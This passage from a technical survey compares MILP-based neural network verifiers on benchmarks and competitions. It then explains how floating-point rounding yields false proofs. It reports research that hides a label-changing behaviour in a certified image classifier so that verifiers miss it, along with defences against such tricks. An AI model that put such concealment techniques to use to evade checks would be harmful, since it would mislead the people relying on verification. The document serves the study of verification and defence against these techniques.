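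Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe Venus2 as 145% faster than nnenum, the next best tool, based on mean times over all queries of 96.6 and 237.0 seconds. Venus2's lead comes from the hard MNIST queries. On ACAS Xu, nnenum was about six times as fast as Venus2. Both nnenum and VeriNet also solved more MNIST queries within 100 seconds than Venus2, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute to the time Venus2 spends building graphs and encoding MILPs.

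These results also provide the comparison between Venus and MIPVerify that was missing in 2020. Venus solved many more queries on ACAS Xu. On MNIST, MIPVerify solved 100 of the 150 queries and Venus solved 89, and MIPVerify was about twice as fast on the two-layer network. Venus's dependency cuts and ideal cuts were therefore not enough to put it ahead of MIPVerify on the MNIST networks.

To find out what made Venus2 faster, Kouvaros and Lomuscio changed one feature at a time and repeated the MNIST tests at 0.05. The last row repeats the original Venus for comparison:

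| Version | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus2 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 383 s | 25, 606 s |
| Venus2, new graph for every split | 25, 6.6 s | 24, 472 s | 17, 1,097 s |
| Venus2, random choice of neuron | 25, 4.3 s | 23, 712 s | 18, 1,105 s |
| Venus2, one thread | 25, 6.0 s | 24, 501 s | 21, 1,154 s |
| Venus | 25, 5.5 s | 3, 1,603 s | 3, 1,595 s |

Choosing neurons by dependency degree clearly helps, since Venus2 solved 25 images on the six-layer network this way and 18 when it chose neurons at random. But the original Venus solved only 3, so most of the improvement must come from something else, such as solving many smaller MILPs or starting from tighter bounds. Parallel solving is not the main reason, because Venus2 still solved 21 images on a single thread.

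Venus2's performance also depends on its settings. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose a splitting depth of 4 or 7 and a threshold between 500 and 10,000 subproblems, depending on the benchmark. They found that intermediate values worked best for both. They tested the effect of these settings on some of the same MNIST benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat better than a user would get on a new network.

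### Venus2 in the 2021 competition

The same three MNIST networks appeared in the 2021 verification competition, where the organisers ran every tool. In the first competition, in 2020, participants ran their own tools on their own computers, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio give this as the reason their results don't always agree with those from 2020.

For 2021, the organisers used 15 images per network at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, which makes 90 queries. The limit was two minutes for the two-layer network and five minutes for the others. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* lists proofs and counterexamples for each tool. Subtracting them from 90 gives the number of queries left undecided, whether because of a timeout or for another reason:

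| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 49 | 21 | 20 |
| VeriNet | 39 | 21 | 30 |
| Debona | 37 | 22 | 31 |
| Marabou | 35 | 19 | 36 |
| Venus2 | 31 | 16 | 43 |
| nnenum | 35 | 12 | 43 |

Venus2 came seventh of ten on this benchmark and decided no more queries than nnenum. This is consistent with the earlier results, but it shows that Venus2's advantage depended on a generous time limit. Venus2 had needed an average of more than five minutes for the hard images on the two deeper networks, so with a five-minute limit it would have run out of time on many of them.

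The winner on these MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN, also relied partly on MILPs. Within a time budget, it used Gurobi and Tjeng and colleagues' formulation to compute the tightest possible bounds for as many neurons as it could. It bounded the remaining neurons on a GPU, where it then ran its own branch-and-bound search. MIPVerify had avoided solving a MILP for each neuron in its main experiments, but the technique was useful as one part of a faster verifier.

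Venus2 entered two other benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, it decided 184 of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, while the four best tools decided 185. The other benchmark, nn4sys, uses networks that predict where a database stores a record. Venus2 decided 35 of its queries and α,β-CROWN decided 75. Venus2's score on nn4sys also implies a penalty for one incorrect result. Tools did not yet have to submit their counterexamples, so the organisers counted a result as incorrect if it alone disagreed with the rest.

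Venus2 placed seventh overall among twelve teams, with 189.2 points against 779.7 for α,β-CROWN. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, and Venus2 competed on only three of the eight scored benchmarks, so it could have earned at most 300. MIPVerify did not compete.

### Changing Gurobi's settings

MIPVerify and Venus both leave Gurobi's search settings largely at their defaults. An automatic search over 62 of these settings found no single combination that was clearly better on average. A combination could solve one query 500 times as fast as the defaults but time out on another that the defaults could solve.

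A portfolio gets around this problem by running up to four combinations at the same time, each on its own core, until one of them finishes. The table shows the share of MNIST test images left undecided with the default settings and with a portfolio. The networks are the 500-neuron network that gave MIPVerify the most trouble and the 2 × 512 network from Venus's own tests:

| Network | Tool | Default settings | Portfolio |
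|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 500 | MIPVerify | 17.66% | 14.96% |
| 1 × 500 | Venus | 9.76% | 6.10% |
| 2 × 512 | MIPVerify | 1.57% | 1.38% |
| 2 × 512 | Venus | 1.63% | 0.58% |

Venus left far fewer images undecided on the 500-neuron network than MIPVerify did, although Venus had 14,400 seconds of processor time per image and MIPVerify had 38,400. With default settings, the two tools were about equal on the 2 × 512 network, although MIPVerify had more time. MIPVerify did better on Kouvaros and Lomuscio's MNIST networks, so neither tool is consistently ahead on images.

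With the portfolio, Venus also lowered the upper bound on the 500-neuron network's adversarial error to 20.41%, which reduced the gap Tjeng and colleagues had left from more than 16 points to about six.

The portfolio version of Venus ran without dependency cuts or ideal cuts, because these require turning off some of Gurobi's own cuts. It still decided more images than Venus with both kinds of cuts did on the 2 × 512 network, where Botoeva and colleagues had shown that these cuts helped. Better solver settings can therefore help more than cuts designed for neural networks, though this test does not show how well the two would work together.

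The time saved depends on the baseline. The usual measure here is mean processor time on images that at least one version solved, with each timeout counted as ten times the limit. By this measure, the portfolio made MIPVerify 4.7 times as fast on the 500-neuron network as Gurobi's default settings did on 32 cores. But Gurobi used those cores inefficiently, and the portfolio was only 2.4 times as fast as the default settings on one core. The portfolio made Venus 10.3 times as fast on the 500-neuron network and 7.3 times as fast on the other. These figures exclude the search for good settings, which took 192 hours per benchmark plus validation time, so a portfolio makes sense only for someone with many similar queries.

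On ACAS Xu, the portfolio made Venus about three times as fast. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu queries even with 38,400 seconds of processor time, so the search could not find better settings for it. This timeout rate is hard to reconcile with Kouvaros and Lomuscio's test, in which MIPVerify solved 125 of 186 queries within 30 minutes.

Running four combinations for every query also wastes the work of the three that don't finish first. In *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) instead predicts which one suits a given query.

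### Agrify against MIPVerify and Venus

Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, aimed to speed up the search for the smallest adversarial change. Their tool, Agrify, first runs a PGD attack on the image. The nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than the one the attack finds, so Agrify needs valid bounds only within that distance. In MIPVerify, the user has to choose this distance. Agrify computes the bounds with symbolic interval propagation, as Venus does, and uses Gurobi to search for the smallest change.

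Zhu and colleagues tested the first 100 MNIST test images on four networks at a radius of 15/255, or about 0.059, with a limit of one hour per image. These are the total times:

| Hidden neurons | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 40, 20 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 512, 512 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500 | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

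They write that Agrify was superior on all four networks, but Venus was between four and eight times as fast on the first three. Agrify was clearly the fastest only on the 500-neuron network, where it was about 35 times as fast as either of the others. They claim a speedup of up to 69 times in the abstract, but this does not match any of the completed runs in the table.

This network labels 98 images correctly. Agrify and MIPVerify both found counterexamples for 4 of them and proved the other 94 robust, while Venus left 4 of the 98 undecided. On the 2 × 512 network, all three tools left one image undecided.

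Agrify and MIPVerify looked for the smallest adversarial change, while Venus could stop at any counterexample within the radius. This difference favours Venus on the first three networks, where most images had such a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues also found that some of Venus's counterexamples did not change the label when rechecked, which they attribute to limited numerical precision.

By default, Agrify searches only for changes that produce the label with the second-highest score. Ruling out such changes does not prove an image robust, because another change might still produce one of the other eight wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they checked the remaining labels in these tests. If they did not, Agrify had an easier problem than MIPVerify, and the claim that Agrify is complete would not hold for these settings.

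Agrify was also three to four times as fast as MIPVerify on two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Zhu and colleagues write that they left Venus out of this test because it does not support the architecture. But these two networks have the same layer sizes as the two smallest MNIST networks, on which Venus had been the fastest tool.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

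Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. These are the first seven, with the role that each tool's developers describe for a MILP solver:

| Place | Tool | Use of a MILP solver |
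|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | for smaller networks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | one of several methods |
| 3 | PyRAT | none mentioned |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | none mentioned; uses Gurobi for linear programs |
| 5 | NNV | none mentioned |
| 6 | CORA | none mentioned |
| 7 | Bright | for some parts of a query |

Sherlock, MIPVerify and Venus did not compete, and no entrant describes a general MILP solver as its main method. The three tools in the table that use such a solver combine it with their own branch-and-bound search on a GPU. Bright, by Peeperkorn and Botoeva, who also led the work on Venus, passes parts of a query from this search to the MILP solver under certain conditions. It is still in development and supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

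ACAS Xu is still one of the regular benchmarks, with 186 queries, as in 2021. The three fully connected MNIST networks on which Venus2 competed are no longer a separate benchmark.

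## Rounding errors and the meaning of an exact answer, from 2021

A verifier that decides every query in a test may still get some wrong. Verifiers are complete only in exact arithmetic, but both the solver and the network compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round the rest. Gurobi works in double precision, with 53 binary digits per number, while image classifiers often run in single precision, with 24.

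Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In double precision, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ is 0, because 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴. In the order 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1, the result is 1. A network's mathematical definition doesn't specify an order, but a program that runs the network has to use one, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program.

### What Gurobi accepts as a solution

Solvers allow small violations of constraints because rounding would otherwise make them reject correct solutions. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a solution may by default violate a constraint by up to 0.000001, and an integer variable may differ from a whole number by up to 0.00001. Both limits are absolute, so they don't depend on the size of the quantities in a constraint.

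A big-M encoding can turn the second limit into a large error. Suppose a tool encodes the first hidden neuron of the small network, whose output never exceeds 2, with M = 1,000,000. If a = 0.00001, Gurobi accepts a as 0 and the neuron as inactive, but the constraint y ≤ M·a lets the neuron output as much as 10. The other upper bound, y ≤ z + M(1 − a), is far too high to prevent this. Gurobi could therefore accept a solution with an output of 10 at x1 = x2 = 0, where the real network outputs 0. With the tight bound u = 2 in place of M, the neuron could output at most 0.00002.

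The error grows in proportion to M. With M = 10,000, which Cheng and colleagues used as their baseline, an inactive neuron could still output 0.1. Encodings with one M for the whole network are the most vulnerable, because M has to be large enough for the neuron with the widest range, which allows the same error in every other neuron. Tight bounds for each neuron, as in MIPVerify, therefore make the answer more accurate as well as faster to compute, although large weights in later layers can still magnify a small error.

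Lowering the tolerance reduces the effect but, as Gurobi notes, cannot eliminate it. Indicator constraints, which need no M, may give more accurate solutions but often take longer to solve.

These tolerances admit extra solutions, so the typical result is a false counterexample. A user can catch it by running the network on the input the solver returns, as Zhu and colleagues did for some of Venus's false counterexamples. Sherlock does this check automatically, because its local search starts by evaluating the network at the input from Gurobi.

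If the input passes this check, the "not robust" answer is correct, provided that the check uses the same program and hardware as in deployment. If the input fails, the query is undecided, since a different input may still be a real counterexample.

### Why a false proof is harder to notice

A "robust" answer doesn't include an input that can be tested on the network. It depends on the solver correctly ruling out every branch, and rounding can make a feasible branch look infeasible or make its minimum look higher than it is. The verifier also rounds when it computes pre-activation bounds. If rounding makes a bound too narrow, the MILP excludes some of the network's possible behavior.

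Gurobi's manual shows how a solvable problem can appear to have no solution. In its example, a script randomly rescales the variables of a linear program unrelated to neural networks. In exact arithmetic, rescaling only changes the units, so the optimal value stays the same. Gurobi solved the original in 1,022 steps. With scaling factors of up to 10⁷, it needed 16,200 steps and warned that the solution violated a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped after 488 steps and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded".

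In a verifier like Lomuscio and Maganti's, a report that no solution exists counts as a proof. The manual recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other, but an M of 1,000,000 and a weight of 0.01 differ by eight.

A user can confirm a linear program's optimum, up to the tolerances, by checking how far the final solution violates the constraints and optimality conditions. MILP has no comparably simple check. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that the company cannot prove mathematically that a MILP solution is truly optimal.

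### Networks built to mislead MIPVerify

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed how large the error can be when someone designs a network to cause it. Its simplest networks have one input between 0 and 1 and assign different labels to different parts of this range. The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether the input 0.75 has an adversarial example anywhere in the range. It does, but MIPVerify reported none for all 8,500 combinations of weights, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

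These networks contain weights of 2⁵⁴ or more. Two huge terms cancel and leave a 1 that determines the label. The network adds its terms in an order that preserves the 1, but the solvers round it away. A user cannot easily prevent this, because commercial solvers rearrange the calculation using methods that their makers often keep secret. Checking for huge weights isn't a reliable defence either. In versions without any single weight of that size, MIPVerify was still wrong about at least 92% of the networks with all three solvers.

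Zombori and colleagues then added a hidden behaviour to a small certified MNIST network. Tjeng and colleagues had reported an adversarial error of exactly 4.38% for the original network at radius 0.1. In the altered network, changing one pixel by about 0.05 changes the label, so the true adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify with Gurobi again reported 4.38%. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the change, because accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.11%.

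A PGD attack found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images, contradicting the verifier. Attacking images that a verifier has declared robust is therefore a useful check, but it can miss the hidden behaviour too. On a modified version of the network, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, the same as on the original network.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight by a tiny random amount, for example by up to one part in a billion. The huge terms then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far too large to be lost in rounding. In about half of cases, this remainder permanently disables the hidden behaviour, and in the rest the behaviour survives but the verifier can detect it.

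With this defence, MIPVerify gave the correct answer for every simple network whose behaviour survived the perturbation. On an altered MNIST network, it exposed the hidden behaviour for 98.3% of the test images, but only for 75.85% when the weight changes were larger, at up to one part in a thousand. A user has to deploy the perturbed network to benefit from the proof. The defence also targets only this kind of manipulation, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

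Verifiers other than MIPVerify also gave wrong results in preliminary tests on the altered MNIST network. Neurify wrongly marked all 1,000 images as safe, nnenum 180 of 980, and a version of ERAN that uses MILPs 33 of 980. Neurify's result may be due to a software fault, since some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. Zombori and colleagues did not test Sherlock or Venus.

### Ordinary networks at the edge of robustness

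Networks like these are dangerous to anyone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that verifiers can also produce false proofs about ordinary networks if an attacker chooses the images.

They trained an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network with Xiao and colleagues' penalty on unstable neurons. For each, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust, at a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They then took three steps:

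1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just declares it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input within the radius at which the correct label's lead over the other labels is smallest.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, staying within the radius, until the running network gives a different label.

They repeated the search for five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The table shows how often they found an input that contradicted MIPVerify:

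| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, MIPVerify's answer was false in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases, the input from the second step had a different label without any random changes.

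The cause was accumulated rounding error. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores varied erratically even though no neuron switched between active and inactive.

Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of robustness, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for normal use. The other 238 answers were not necessarily correct either, because in some of those cases the verifier ran out of time before they could move the image close enough to the edge.

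Better training cannot remove such images. Suppose a network is robust at one image and misclassifies another. As the first image gradually changes into the second, the smallest margin within the radius changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it must be positive but smaller than any given rounding error.

A natural response is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, or by requiring the correct label to lead by a minimum amount. This makes a "robust" answer more credible for an ordinary network. A minimum lead would probably have excluded most of the 82 cases, since random changes never overcame a lead of more than 0.00032. But Jia and Rinard stress that a margin gives no guarantee unless someone has proved that the total error is smaller than the margin. A designer can also scale up a network's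 scores until the rounding error exceeds any fixed lead. For the altered MNIST network, verifying at a slightly larger radius would not help, because rounding hides an entire behaviour.

The loose bounds of incomplete verifiers give them an accidental safety margin against rounding errors, and more exact verifiers have less of it. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify reported all 64 as robust. The margin doesn't guarantee correct results, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave wrong results on all five implementations.

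### Making the arithmetic reliable

A verifier can avoid false proofs by always rounding outward, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the true lower bound on a neuron's input is −0.000000001, ordinary rounding might give 0 and make the neuron appear always active. Outward rounding keeps the bound below 0, so the neuron stays unstable. Rounding can then only widen the bounds, so a "robust" answer holds in exact arithmetic.

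Images very close to the edge may remain undecided, so the tool is no longer fully complete. A "not robust" answer still needs to be checked by running the network. In a MILP-based verifier, the solver and every step that prepares the MILP must also compute their limits conservatively. Jia and Rinard considered this approach more practical than exact arithmetic.

Rounding outward by a fixed amount may not fully protect a verifier from rounding errors. ReluVal, an earlier verifier by Wang and colleagues, uses this method and gave correct answers for the simplest networks of Zombori and colleagues, who could not run it on the MNIST network. After reading its code, they suspected that a network designed specifically for ReluVal could make it give a wrong answer.

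A verifier that rounds outward covers its own rounding errors, but not necessarily those of the deployed network. To cover both, it must be given the network's number format and convolution method, and allow for every order of addition the hardware might use. Switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise chip can invalidate the proof. In 2025, researchers exploited this gap by building classifiers that swap their labels only in certain deployment environments. They proved that every sound verifier they knew of gives wrong results on these networks, including verifiers that account for their own rounding errors.

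Exact arithmetic with fractions would make both "robust" and "not robust" answers correct for the network on paper. MILP solvers of this kind exist, but Jia and Rinard list three obstacles:

- The solvers are unlikely to be fast enough for the amount of computation in a neural network.
- The verifier would also have to compute its bounds exactly.
- The answers would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, which they knew of no deep learning library offering.

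Another approach is to change the network so that its rounding errors can be removed. The weights and neuron outputs of a quantised network take only evenly spaced values. If both are multiples of 0.1, every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 0.01. If the accumulated error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result. The verifier and the deployed program then compute the same function, which protects both kinds of answer if the verifier's search is also exact. However, the proof applies only to the quantised network, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

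### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also keep its fast floating-point search and produce a proof for a simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs that mirror the verifier's search. Each branching point records which neuron the verifier split into active and inactive cases. Each final branch lists multipliers that combine its linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

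A proof that the small network's output never falls below −0.1 can split on the second neuron, as the earlier search did. In the active case, the output is h1 − x2 + x1, and the proof lists a multiplier of 1 for h1 ≥ x1 + x2 and 2 for x1 ≥ 0. Multiplying the constraints by these values and adding them shows that the output is at least 0. In the inactive case, h1 ≥ 0 with a multiplier of 1 is enough.

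A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are correct, which it can do with exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors. If an error led to a wrong conclusion, the sums would not produce a contradiction and the checker would reject the proof.

This protects a "robust" answer against rounding errors and software faults in the verifier. For a "not robust" answer, the counterexample is the proof. As with exact arithmetic, the proof covers the network as mathematically defined, but not rounding in the deployed program.

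Such proofs can be extremely large because the verifier records many intermediate results that it may never use. Isac and colleagues remove the unused results. Depending on the benchmark, this reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Their method works with a verifier that does its own branching and solves linear programs, so it would not work directly with Sherlock, MIPVerify or Venus, which leave much of the search to a general MILP solver.

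### Whether published results have held up

None of these studies shows that a published MNIST or CIFAR-10 figure from Sherlock, MIPVerify or Venus was wrong because of rounding. MIPVerify reported 4.38% instead of 100% for a network that Zombori and colleagues had built to make it give a wrong answer. Jia and Rinard's false proofs are for darkened images that were not in the original test sets.

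Zombori and colleagues also provide some evidence for one published figure, the unaltered MNIST network's adversarial error of 4.38%. They made small random changes to the network's weights and reran MIPVerify on all 10,000 test images. With changes of up to one part in a million or one part in a billion, the answer was the same for every image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the error was 4.37%, a net difference of one image. If many of the original answers had depended on chance rounding, more of them should have changed. The test covers only one network and does not rule out an error that affects every run in the same way.

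Individual errors also occur on networks that were not designed to mislead a verifier, such as the MNIST networks on which Venus returned its false counterexamples. Jia and Rinard also cite earlier reports that MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned undefined values for some pruned networks. A few such errors would barely change an adversarial error computed over 10,000 images, since each image counts for 0.01 percentage points, but they matter more to someone who relies on the proof for one particular image.

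Wrong "robust" answers may also have gone unnoticed. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the usual benchmarks don't come with known correct answers, so a false proof is hard to detect if no other verifier finds a counterexample. The paper introduces a benchmark that includes queries with hidden counterexamples, on which any "robust" answer must be wrong.
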